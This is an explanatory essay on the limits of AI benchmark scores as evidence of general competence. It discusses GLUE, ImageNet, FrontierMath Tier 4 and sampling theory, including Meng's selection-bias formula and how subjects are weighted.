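# What benchmark scores can and cannot show about general competence

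## Benchmarks, scores and the claims drawn from them

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a set of test tasks with a scoring rule that a research community uses to compare systems. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, researchers use them to judge whether a new method beats an old one, and company heads quote them to shareholders. Each benchmark contains a limited number of specific tasks, but people often draw much wider conclusions from the scores. Some of these conclusions concern general competence, which means reliable performance across a wide range of tasks, including tasks that were not in the test. Psychologists and educators have long studied when a test result justifies such a conclusion, and much of the vocabulary for discussing AI benchmarks comes from their work.

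### One score, several claims

Suppose a group of chemists writes 200 multiple-choice questions and gives them to a language model, which answers 170 correctly. Each question is an item. The metric is the rule that turns the answers into a number, here one point per correct answer, averaged over the items. The score is the result, 85%. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) reserve the term "benchmark" for a dataset and metric that researchers have adopted as a shared way of comparing methods, so the chemists' test does not yet qualify.

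Even a plain average involves a judgement about how much each subject should count. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, has 303 questions in chemistry and 1,763 in law. Law results therefore count nearly six times as much as chemistry results, though there is no prior reason to think law is a better sign of intelligence.

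People could draw quite different claims from the 85%. The most modest is that the model answered 170 of these 200 questions correctly, on that day and with those instructions. This claim requires little more than a correct answer key, though that is harder to guarantee than it sounds. A broader claim is that the model would correctly answer about 85% of new questions from the same chemists. This is a statistical estimate, and it can be wrong if the training data contained the original questions or their answers, a problem researchers call contamination.

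"The model knows chemistry" is a claim about a target domain, the full range of tasks and situations that the speaker means to cover. Chemistry includes planning a synthesis and working out why one failed, and multiple-choice questions don't test either very directly. "The model could do useful laboratory work" is a claim about a different kind of task. The test then serves as a proxy, something people measure in place of what they care about because they believe the two go together. They may well go together among chemistry students, since most students who sit the written paper have also spent time in a laboratory, but a language model has not. Someone may also read the 85% as a sign of general intelligence, which is a construct, an attribute that people can't observe directly and have to infer from behaviour.

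These claims all use the same arithmetic but differ in how much else a person has to assume. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) write this as M ∧ A → I, where the measurement M and the additional assumptions A together support the inference I. They hold that a score by itself measures, at best, performance relative to one dataset and one problem. People who disagree about what a benchmark shows are therefore usually disagreeing about the assumptions.

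A score also differs from a capability, which is what a system can do under suitable conditions rather than what it did on one occasion. A model that gets 85% on the chemistry questions when it has to answer immediately may do better with time to work through each one.

### Computer purchases and speech recognition

Early benchmarks helped people choose which computers to buy. Raji and colleagues recount that in 1962 a series called Standard EDP Reports compared machines on prototype tasks, so customers didn't have to weigh every feature of every vendor's product. By 1976 the US government was using standard libraries of mock programs when it bought computers, for jobs such as file management and word processing. These buyers knew what they needed the machine for, and the test programs imitated that work.

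AI research took up the method in earnest after a series of broken promises. Freiesleben and Zezulka recall that in 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert assigned students to build a large part of an artificial visual system in one summer. DARPA, the US defence research agency that paid for much of this work, eventually had to find out whether anyone had made progress. In the late 1980s, it responded with the Common Task Framework. It has three elements: a public training dataset in which every observation carries a label, a set of enrolled competitors who each try to infer a rule for predicting the labels, and a referee who scores the rules. The referee uses data that the competitors have not seen, so memorising the training examples does not help. The framework let researchers check an idea every hour, when previously they had updated their results twice a year.

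DARPA and its contractors applied this approach to narrow, practical tasks, mainly speech recognition and machine translation. The target domain of a speech recogniser is fairly clear, so anyone who doubted a score could ask whether the test recordings resembled the speech the system would process in use. The same is true of MNIST, a later benchmark of small grey images of handwritten digits. Current methods classify about 99.87% of them correctly, and researchers regard the problem of reading such digits as solved.

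### From accuracy to intelligence

The descriptions have since grown more ambitious. Sühr and colleagues begin with MNIST (1998) and ImageNet (2009), a large collection of labelled photographs. The creators of both called them datasets or databases for assessing a model's accuracy. The MMLU paper of 2020 set out to "measure knowledge acquired during pretraining", the stage at which a model learns from a large amount of text. By 2024, the paper on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, described MMLU and two other benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard and ARC, as measures of "general intelligence", a claim the creators of those three had not made.

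BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult language-model tasks, has a similar history. The paper that introduced it made no claim about underlying abilities. In 2025 the paper on its successor, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, described the older set as a test of "general reasoning capabilities" and described its own tasks in much the same way. The items in BIG-Bench Hard had not changed, and other researchers had given them a grander description without any new evidence about what they measure.

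These are a few illustrative quotations, not a count across the literature, and the early papers were less modest than the contrast suggests. Raji and colleagues quote the 2009 ImageNet paper on its "comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world", and the paper for SuperGLUE, a 2019 set of English language tasks, on "general-purpose language understanding". Talk of generality therefore goes back at least to 2009, but the kind of claim seems to have changed. Coverage of the image world is a claim about a target domain, so a critic can look for missing images, whereas "general intelligence" is a construct with no list of tasks against which to check the benchmark.

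Outside research papers, benchmark scores are often read as evidence of general competence. Moritz Hardt, writing for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, notes that the heads of technology companies now recite their MMLU scores in presentations to shareholders. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, with record scores on a range of tests, its president Greg Brockman suggested that people might one day date the creation of artificial general intelligence to about that time, and perhaps to that model.

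### FrontierMath Tier 4, July 2025 to September 2026

Scores have also risen much faster than test writers expected, most clearly in mathematics. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath, a set of 300 original, unpublished problems. The leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. According to Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao thought the hardest might go unsolved for several years. In July 2025 Epoch added a still harder set, Tier 4. Its 50 problems came mostly from professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each spent some weeks on a small research project and turned the result into a question whose answer a computer can check. Epoch warned that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

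In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model may reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short program that returns its answer. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none. The software that gives the model its prompts and tools is called a harness.

Sina put the best score at launch at about 5%. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gives 6.3%, for OpenAI's o4-mini. Epoch was scoring models on 48 of the 50 problems, so the two figures differ by less than one problem. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48, or 31%, while a version of GPT-5.2 that used less compute scored 17%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 38%. In June Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was at 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5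 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and in September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 97.6% for the new model. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that each problem had been solved at least once by some AI system, which is a looser standard than a perfect score by one system.

However, Epoch changed the problem set between the 38% and 88% scores. After a review found many errors, Epoch corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7 on 12 June 2026, leaving 43, two of them public. The faulty problems probably lowered the earlier scores, since a model could lose the point even when its answer was right. The earlier and later scores are therefore not strictly comparable.

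The correction cannot account for most of the rise, though. The revision left around thirty of the private problems unchanged. At launch, the models Epoch had tested had together solved three Tier 4 problems, so they had solved at most three of these. Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems, so it solved all or all but one of the unchanged ones.

Privileged access is a more serious worry. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* states that the company could see 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems then in use, with their solutions. If this access had inflated the scores, OpenAI's models should have done better on those 28 than on the problems Epoch had held back, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 and 55% of the held-back problems. This is fairly reassuring about GPT-5.4 Pro, but only indirect evidence about Astra,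 whose 97.6% comes from OpenAI's own announcement.

Epoch scores only the final answer, so a correct answer is a proxy for sound mathematics. In the three early successes, the models relied on assumptions that were true but that they had not properly justified. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. This is one expert's account of one problem, but a percentage score cannot show how a model reached its answer.

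So the rise on these problems is mostly real, and a newer result suggests that it extends to fresh problems of a similar kind. TheoPhysEval, a test of 50 research problems in theoretical physics, uses only unpublished results to rule out contamination. Leading models solved about 60% of the problems in preliminary results in September 2026, and Astra scored nearly 90% once the set was complete. When the researchers gave the model their own solutions to find out where it had gone wrong, it pointed to subtle errors in them, and after a review they credited it with 49 of 50, according to unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026). A review that starts from a model's apparent failures will tend to raise its score, but even the unreviewed figure is very high. The physicist who began the project does not plan another set, because the contributors had already submitted the hardest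 problems they could devise.

Mathematics includes more than problems with known, checkable answers. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, took 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and required each system to prove or disprove them in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify proofs. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two of them, or 3%. This does not contradict the 97.6%, because each Tier 4 problem had been solved by its author within weeks, whereas the Erdős conjectures were chosen because no mathematician has settled them. Nor is 3% an upper limit for AI. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October with results on open problems, from an unreleased model that had tried about 4,000, though researchers were still calling for independent verification.

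Astra's lead in mathematics does not extend to every other field. In OpenAI's table, it leads Claude Fable 5.1 by almost ten points on Tier 4 but trails it by almost eight on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many subjects. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, finds the same kind of split in Epoch's combined indices, where Astra's 170 in mathematics is a record but its 164 in software engineering is below Fable 5.1's 167. Mathematics may also be a poor guide to the pace of progress elsewhere, because its answers are right or wrong and models can therefore learn from their mistakes. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* explains this, then asks whether AI will soon take over everyone else's work too. Answering yes on the basis of benchmark scores requires the kind of inference that Raji and colleagues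 rejected in 2021, arguing that any benchmark is finite, specific and tied to a context.

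## The "whole wide world" argument, premise by premise

Raji and colleagues took the title of their 2021 paper from a 1974 Sesame Street storybook. In the story, the Muppet Grover visits a museum whose owners promise to show "everything in the whole wide world". He passes through the Carrot Room, the Tall Hall and a room of things that can tickle you. When he thinks he has seen it all, he opens a door labeled "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. Raji and colleagues think researchers make the same mistake as the museum's owners when they present a benchmark as a measure of general ability.

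The paper is an essay and doesn't number its steps, but the argument comes apart into four premises and a conclusion:

1. A benchmark contains a finite number of specific tasks.
2. Its makers picked those tasks because they were easy to obtain, and not from a theory of the ability in question.
3. Its data come from particular places, languages and people.
4. A claim of general ability needs evidence that reaches beyond such tasks and such data.
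5. So the score cannot support the claim.

Most of the evidence concerns the benchmarks ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018 with a harder successor, SuperGLUE. The paper uses "generality" in a narrower sense than artificial general intelligence, which it sets aside. It discusses claims that one kind of ability, such as vision or language, holds in any context, and treats this as the question that logically comes first.

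### Finite and specific

The first premise is hard to dispute. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) consists of nine tasks in English. In one, the system judges whether a sentence is grammatical, in another whether a film review is positive, and in several others whether one sentence follows from another. Every item consists of one or two sentences, so a system could get a perfect score without writing a paragraph, following a long story or holding a conversation.

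ImageNet is far larger, but it was also more ambitious. Its lead creator, Fei-Fei Li, later called it an attempt to map the entire world of objects. The version used in its annual competition had 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million images. According to Raji and colleagues, the ImageNet team said this scale was already limiting how much people could label by hand.

### How GLUE and SuperGLUE got their tasks

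Raji and colleagues argue that if these benchmarks tested a general ability, their makers would have chosen the tasks systematically or by reference to a theory of that ability. Instead, the tasks look to them like "samples of convenience", meaning tasks that the makers could easily get.

GLUE fits this description fairly well. Wang and colleagues based all nine of its datasets on existing ones, which they described as "implicitly agreed upon by the NLP community as challenging and interesting" (NLP is natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language).

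Raji and colleagues also mistakenly write that GLUE's tasks came from about 30 proposals gathered in an informal survey of its makers' colleagues. Those proposals were for GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, and came from a public call (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019, *SuperGLUE*). The SuperGLUE team discarded many of them because they had licensing problems or complicated formats, or because existing systems already did nearly as well as people. The team then tried the remaining tasks on people and on BERT, a leading language model of the time, and dropped any that people could not do without extensive training or that were too easy for BERT. Eight tasks were left, two of them from GLUE.

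Raji and colleagues call this procedure "arbitrary", which is a little harsh. The SuperGLUE team published its criteria, including that each task should test the ability to understand and reason about English texts. But no criterion addressed whether the eight tasks together covered the ways people use language. The team also acknowledged that it had no fair way to weight the tasks, so it weighted them equally. One task has 146 test items and another about 10,000, so a single item in the small task moves the overall score nearly 70 times as much as one in the large task.

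The SuperGLUE team filtered for difficulty by keeping tasks on which BERT did badly, so a system like BERT would score lower on SuperGLUE than on a fair cross-section of language tasks. A convenient choice of tasks can therefore understate a system's ability as well as overstate it.

GLUE contains the best evidence that the choice of tasks matters. Besides the nine main tasks, its makers wrote a diagnostic set of 1,100 examples. For this set, unlike the main tasks, they first listed the linguistic phenomena they wanted to cover, including double negation, quantifiers and common-sense knowledge, and then wrote sentence pairs to test each one. By July 2019 the best system had reached 88.4 on the main tasks, slightly above the 87.1 that Wang and colleagues give for non-expert humans. On the diagnostic set, the best systems scored only 0.42 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while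 people scored 0.80. On some phenomena the systems did no better than chance.

The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the 0.80 came from six language researchers and the 87.1 from ordinary annotators. But the SuperGLUE paper later reported that hired crowdworkers scored 0.77 on a slightly simplified version of the diagnostic items, so expertise explains little of the gap. The main score alone suggested that machines had caught up with people at understanding English, but the planned set showed that they had not.

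GLUE's diagnostic set was planned, but it does not measure general ability. GLUE's creators picked the examples by hand to illustrate particular phenomena, and warned that they did not expect the results to reflect overall performance. They offered the set as a tool for finding errors.

### A dictionary as a list of things to see

ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, each standing for one concept. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes how ImageNet's makers collected images from the web, often from the photo site Flickr, and sorted them under WordNet's nouns. They then asked paid online workers to confirm that each picture contained the object named by its label. The workers saw no alternative labels, so they could approve an acceptable label even where another category fitted better.

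The compilers of WordNet wanted to organise English vocabulary and had no reason to ask which things people photograph. *Image Classification and Retrieval from User-Supplied Tags* (2014) compared ImageNet with the tags that Flickr users give their pictures. Common tags such as "cosplay", "macro" and "vintage" were missing from WordNet, and ImageNet poorly covered many categories that matter to people sorting personal photos. The paper also stresses the difficulty of building a collection that includes every important visual concept, and says it does not mean to disparage the ImageNet team.

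The charge of arbitrariness needs some qualification here too. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers drew the first year's categories at random from ImageNet and then removed the obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they dropped "New Zealand beach", which Raji and colleagues cite as an example of an odd category, because it was hard to mark where in a picture the beach was.

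Drawing categories at random protects against picking favourites, but the sample can only represent the list the organisers draw from, which statisticians call the sampling frame. Here, the list was a set of English nouns for which the team had already found pictures. Even if the categories are a decent sample of that list, they may not represent what people see.

### Do newer benchmarks choose their tasks better?

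GLUE and ImageNet are only two cases, and both are old. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) made a much broader check in *Measuring what Matters*. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for those that mention both benchmarks and language models, then narrowed the results to 445 papers that introduce a benchmark. Twenty-nine expert reviewers answered a fixed list of questions about each paper, including how the benchmark's makers had selected its items.

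| Method of selection | What it involves | Share using it at all | Share using only this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Defining a space of tasks and choosing items within it strategically | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion | Filtering a larger set by stated rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Random | Defining a space of tasks and drawing items at random | 17.1% | 7.0% |
| Convenience | Taking items from readily accessible datasets | 27.0% or 39.3% | 12.3% |

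The last row has two figures because the paper describes the result in two ways. According to the results section, 12.3% of benchmarks relied exclusively on convenience sampling and "another 27.0%" used it as part of their strategy, or 39.3% in total. According to the recommendations, 27.0% "used convenience sampling", which reads like a total.

On either reading, the second premise is too sweeping as a claim about benchmarks in general. More than half of the benchmark makers deliberately selected at least some of their tasks from a defined space. Still, convenience sampling is common, and random selection is rare, even though it gives the firmest basis for generalising from items to a domain.

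The part of the premise about theory is better supported. Most of the papers (78.2%) define what their benchmarks are meant to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Different researchers use "harmlessness", for example, to mean different things. Only 53.4% present evidence that the benchmark measures what its makers say it does, and only 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks consist of complete real-world tasks.

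The reviewers found that the claims in 435 papers were consistent with the papers' own definitions, while those in only 18 were not. Benchmark makers therefore seldom claim more than their own definitions support. But this is a weak standard when the definition is very broad, and 196 of the benchmarks were presented as covering everything in the definition, compared with 253 that covered only part of it.

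These figures depend on the reviewers' judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

### Where the data come from

The main source for the third premise is *No Classification without Representation* by Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017), who used text and web-address information to try to identify the country each ImageNet picture came from. Among the images they could locate, about 45% came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. The ImageNet team had tried to avoid such a skew by translating its search terms into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Raji and colleagues give the figure for India as 1.2%. They also apply to ImageNet a figure of over 60% for a few Western countries,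 but the original study reports that figure for another collection, Open Images.

A score may be accurate despite an uneven mix of countries, since a photograph of a screwdriver may look much the same everywhere. To test whether the mix mattered, Shankar and colleagues asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find web images matching certain labels from communities they identified with, and ran these through a classifier trained on ImageNet. It recognised the Indian bridegrooms far less reliably than those in the standard test images, and tended to label them as chain mail, a kind of armour. ImageNet's own test set could do little to reveal this failure, because its makers had gathered the test images in much the same way as the training images.

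The researchers focused on labels for people and highlighted those with noticeable differences, while for some other labels the classifier did about equally well across countries. The study is therefore good evidence that the origin of the data can matter a great deal, but much weaker evidence about how often it does. A skewed collection might also rank competing models correctly even if their scores don't hold elsewhere.

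Language benchmarks have a similar restriction, which their names tend to obscure. GLUE stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation, but it tests only English, and much of its text comes from film reviews, news, Wikipedia and the question site Quora. Raji and colleagues note that the benchmark targets one specific language rather than "language" in the abstract.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

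A claim of general ability needs more than this. When Microsoft's DeBERTa model overtook the human score on SuperGLUE in January 2021, the company called it "an important milestone toward general AI". The result showed that the model did well on eight English tasks, selected partly for their licences and simple formats. Anyone who concludes from this that the model understands language in general would have to explain why those eight tasks represent all the others. According to Raji and colleagues, understanding language also draws on knowledge of the world and a sense of what the other person is thinking, and text-only tasks cannot test either thoroughly.

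One can draw two conclusions from this, and the paper contains both. The weak one is that these particular datasets do not measure general ability, and the strong one is that no dataset could. Raji and colleagues state the strong one when they write that general-purpose capabilities "cannot be adequately embodied in data-defined benchmarks".

The weak conclusion seems right. Machines scored above people on GLUE's main benchmark but below them on its diagnostic set, and a classifier trained on ImageNet mislabeled photos of Indian weddings. But the conclusion is only about evidence, since a system with a meaningless score could be competent or incompetent. Samuel Bowman, who worked on both GLUE and SuperGLUE, has since warned against underclaiming, or understating what systems can do.

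One objection to the strong conclusion is that useful tests also leave things out. A pollster who questions a thousand voters leaves out nearly the whole electorate, and a driving examiner sees half an hour of what may be fifty years on the road. If omission alone made a test worthless, every poll and examination would be worthless. People trust a good poll because the pollster picked the thousand voters by a rule that connects them to everyone else. So the first premise gives the strong conclusion little support on its own. The conclusion depends mainly on the second and third premises, which are facts about how people built certain datasets, and someone could build the next one differently.

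A benchmark only has to represent its domain. The museum story makes this harder to see, since Grover's museum is absurd because its owners promised it would contain everything. A museum with one well-chosen beetle from each family would lack nearly every beetle in the world but could still teach a visitor a good deal about beetles. Bean and colleagues likewise treat a benchmark's items as a sample from a much larger set of possible items, and recommend random or stratified sampling (dividing the domain into parts and drawing from each). They say a small dataset with better sampling can be more valid than a large one.

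Raji and colleagues reply to people who want to repair general benchmarks that the solution to the museum's problem "is not to add more rooms". This is a persuasive answer to proposals for bigger benchmarks. Open Images, released in 2016, has roughly 6,000 labels to the ImageNet competition's 1,000, yet Shankar and colleagues found much the same skew, with more than 32% of the images they could locate coming from the United States and only 1% from China. Adding items reduces the random error in a score but doesn't correct a bias in how people choose them. However, the reply doesn't address the pollster's suggestion, which is to choose the rooms by a better rule.

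A better defence of the strong conclusion starts from a distinction that Raji and colleagues make in passing. Knowledge of a language, such as how negation works, is relatively self-contained, so a test writer could hope to list its parts and cover them, whereas knowledge of the world is open-ended. A pollster can sample from an electoral register, but nobody has a list of everything a person might do with language, so a test writer cannot give each task a known chance of selection. On this reading, "general language understanding" does not define a population to sample from.

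This seems correct for claims with no limits, which are the claims the museum story mocks. It does not apply to someone who first says which tasks the claim covers, even if the range is very wide. For example, a developer who says a model can answer the questions people ask a national tax helpline has named a domain, and the helpline's records could supply the list of questions.

### Surveying instead of racing

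The alternatives proposed by Raji and colleagues go partly in this direction. Their first recommendation is to return benchmarks to concrete tasks with a clear scope and context, like the speech recognition tests of the 1980s. Bean and colleagues give a modern example, GSM8K, which is a set of school mathematics problems. They consider it a generally valid measure of performance on such problems, and are more doubtful only when people extend the result to logical reasoning.

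For broader questions about what a system can do, Raji and colleagues recommend methods other than benchmarks. A test suite lists the types of input a system may meet and includes tests for each, much as GLUE's diagnostic set does. In an audit, the tester balances the items across groups of people and reports each group's results separately. Buolamwini and Gebru did this with commercial face-analysis systems in 2018 and found the highest error rates for darker-skinned women, a disparity that could not be seen in the overall accuracy figures. In adversarial testing, researchers look for pairs of nearly identical inputs where the system succeeds on one and fails on the other. They can also look for patterns in a system's errors and might find, for example, that a program for judging the tone of reviews fails on sarcasm. In ablation testing, they remove one component of a system at a time to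 see what each contributes. They can also measure how much energy and memory a system needs.

The paper connects these proposals with the origin of the word "benchmark". A bench mark was a mark on a building that showed a surveyor where to place a levelling instrument. Surveyors want to know the shape of the land and have little interest in who has gone furthest along one path.

Several of these alternatives are also finite sets of items chosen by particular people. If the strong conclusion followed from datasets being finite, it would apply to test suites and audits too. They avoid this objection because researchers use them for the more modest purpose of finding where a system fails, and a few examples can establish a failure. But the proposals leave a gap, because a hospital or school deciding whether a system is competent enough to use also needs positive evidence, which a list of known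 failures provides only indirectly.

### Models that accept any task in words

The datasets and systems that Raji and colleagues wrote about differed from today's. For SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues trained a separate copy of BERT for each of the eight tasks, which the rules allowed because they did not require a system to share anything between tasks. The "general" score was an average over eight specialized models, none of which could attempt a ninth task without new training data. A current language model can attempt whatever task it is instructed to do, so the same model can attempt a chemistry test and a FrontierMath problem without preparation for either.

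This weakens the first premise somewhat. The test is still finite, but anyone who can type can now make up a task that is in no benchmark and see how the model does. Researchers can also draw new items from a wide domain without training a new model for each kind. Raji and colleagues granted that the transfer of linguistic knowledge from one task to another is a specific and potentially well-defined kind of generality, and researchers can test for it much more directly now than they could with BERT.

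The third premise still holds, because people still write benchmark items in particular languages and places. It is now complicated by contamination, which Bean and colleagues consider likely even when developers act in good faith. An item that was new to systems in 2019 may well be in the training data of today's systems.

The point about text-only tasks applies less now that models can handle images and sound, but the tests have been slower to change. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 110 critical publications. One recurring complaint is that evaluators concentrate on text and test a model once, in isolation, although people increasingly use these systems interactively and in combination with others. More than half of the publications date from 2023 or later, so the criticism has grown as models have advanced. The reviewers found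 them by following citations outwards from the paper by Raji and colleagues, which will have favoured authors who share its concerns. The stakes have also grown because benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk under the EU's AI Act.

The second premise may matter most for current models, because benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can score. SuperGLUE accepted only tasks whose automatic scores matched human judgement, which ruled out some tasks that involve writing text. The preference has lasted. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of benchmarks use exact matching for at least part of their scoring, so that an answer counts only if it is identical to the one on file. A model that accepts any task in words can attempt to draft a letter or advise on a decision, but exact matching cannot score the result because these tasks have no single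 correct answer.

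## What a sample of tasks shows about a larger domain

A test of a thousand tasks can describe a domain of a million if the tester chooses the tasks well. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, compares sampling to tasting soup. If the cook has stirred well, one spoonful is enough to judge the flavour, however large the pot. Drawing tasks at random serves the same purpose as stirring, because it gives every task in the domain the same chance of being included.

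### The error of a random sample

Suppose a model can solve half of the million tasks. If a tester draws 1,000 of them at random, the score will usually be close to 50%, because lucky and unlucky draws tend to cancel out. The standard error is the typical distance between the score and the true rate. For a true rate p and n random items, it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model's true success rate in a domain is 50%, its score on 1,000 tasks drawn independently at random from that domain has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The score would fall within 3.1 points of the true rate in roughly 95 out of 100 such tests.

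The size of the domain hardly affects the standard error. The exact calculation multiplies the standard error by √(1 − f), where f is the share of the domain in the test, but here that only changes 1.581 points to 1.580. The number of items matters much more, although halving the error takes four times as many. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31% on 48 problems from FrontierMath Tier 4. If those problems were a random sample, the standard error would be about 6.7 points, so a gap of a few points between two models on such a set could easily be luck.

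### When the sample is not random

Few benchmark makers draw their items at random, as Bean and colleagues found, and the standard error says nothing about mistakes that come from a lopsided choice. Meng derived a formula that covers any method of choosing. Give each task in the domain two numbers. R is 1 if the task is in the test and 0 if it isn't, and G is 1 if the model solves the task and 0 if it doesn't. Then the score minus the true rate is

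error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between R and G across the whole domain, f is again the share of the domain in the test, and σ is the standard deviation of G, which is 0.5 when the model can solve half the tasks.

The formula follows from the definition of the score, which is the average of R × G divided by the average of R, since only tasks in the test count. Subtracting the average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing this standard deviation by f gives the middle term. Because the derivation uses only algebra, the formula holds exactly for every test, provided the scoring is correct.

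Now take 1,000 tasks out of 1,000,000, with a correlation of 0.01:

error = 0.01 × √(0.999/0.001) × 0.5 ≈ 0.01 × 31.6 × 0.5 ≈ 0.158

The model scores about 66% when its true rate is 50%. This 16-point error is ten times the standard error of a random sample of the same size, so these 1,000 tasks are about as informative as 10 random ones.

A correlation of 0.01 describes quite a strong preference. To produce it, the test must contain about 658 tasks that the model can solve and 342 that it can't, so the tester picked solvable tasks at nearly twice the rate of the others. The correlation looks small only because the tester left out more than 99.8% of both kinds. A benchmark could plausibly have a preference this strong. Tasks with short, checkable answers are easier to put in a test, and they may also be easier for models, which can practise on them in training. A benchmark can also favour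 tasks that the model can't solve. For example, SuperGLUE's filter for difficulty makes the correlation negative for a model like BERT.

Random drawing keeps the correlation to a typical size of about 1/√N, where N is the number of tasks in the domain. For a million tasks, that is 0.001. This is small enough to offset the large middle term in the formula, which is why the size of the domain doesn't matter when tasks are drawn at random. Without random drawing, nothing makes the correlation shrink as the domain grows, and the same slight correlation causes a larger error in a large domain than in a small one.

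Adding tasks reduces a test's error much less when the tasks are not chosen at random. Expanding a random test from 1,000 tasks to 10,000 cuts the standard error from 1.6 points to 0.5. But if the tester keeps picking solvable tasks at nearly twice the rate of the others, the score stays at about 66% and the error at about 16 points, because the correlation in the formula rises to about 0.03 and offsets the larger f. The correlation would stay at 0.01 only if the tester chose more even-handedly as the test grew. The error would then drop to about 5 points, still ten times that of a random sample. In the meantime, the margin of error calculated in the usual way keeps narrowing around the wrong number. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves".

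His main example is the 2016 US presidential election. Using a large survey, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between voting for Donald Trump and reporting that vote to the survey. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, are no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

Meng could estimate the correlation because the election revealed the true result. The sample alone can't reveal the correlation, since everyone in it responded and there is nobody to compare them with. Benchmark users have no equivalent of an election result, because nobody ever runs the model on the entire domain. Keeping some questions private can expose contamination, but if the same people wrote them in the same way as the public ones, they have the same selection bias.

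The correlation also differs from model to model, since each model solves different tasks. If two models succeed and fail on much the same tasks, their scores will be off by similar amounts, and their ranking may still be correct. If one is unusually good at the kinds of questions that benchmarks include, the ranking can be wrong too.

### Law, chemistry and the choice of weights

Even a perfect sample leaves one thing undecided, which is how much each part of the domain should count. Suppose two models take MMLU's 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, with the following invented results:

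| | Law | Chemistry | Average over all questions | Average of the two subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 85.6% | 75% |
| Model B | 70% | 90% | 72.9% | 80% |

Model A wins by almost 13 points if every question counts equally, but loses by 5 if every subject counts equally. Both averages are correct, and adding more questions of the same kinds would not settle which model is better. Model A leads whenever law has more than 60% of the weight, and MMLU's question counts happen to give law 85%.

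A law firm and a chemical company could each weight a benchmark's subjects sensibly for their own work, and they would buy different models. But someone who wants to know which model is more competent in general has no such purpose for choosing weights. Sühr and colleagues point out that if subjects are weighted by their number of questions, a developer could raise a model's average by training it further on legal questions, yet it would be absurd to say that this had raised the model's general intelligence.

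The weights in a sample come from the claim the sample is meant to support, not from sampling theory. A pollster gives each voter equal weight because each has one vote, and for a tax helpline the natural weight of a question is how often people ask it.

### Is "all tasks" a domain?

Counting all tasks equally does not avoid the choice, because someone still has to decide what counts as one task. Translating a letter could be a single task, or there could be a separate task for every letter and every pair of languages. That decision determines how much weight translation gets.

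Even with an agreed list of tasks, weighting them all equally can give every program the same score. Suppose a program is given the first two digits of each three-digit binary string and has to predict the third. A program that always repeats the second digit is right about 000, 100, 011 and 111, and wrong about the other four strings. A program that always predicts the opposite digit is right about those four instead. Every possible rule gets four out of eight, because each pair of opening digits is followed by 0 in one string and by 1 in another.

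The no-free-lunch theorem generalises this example. David Wolpert proved a version for learning methods in 1996, and he and William Macready proved one for search methods in 1997. If every possible relation between inputs and outputs counts equally, all learning methods do equally well, on average, on inputs they haven't seen. A method that beats another on some problems must lose by the same amount on the rest. Similarly, averaged over all possible functions, no method of searching for a function's highest value is better than any other, as long as none checks the same point twice.

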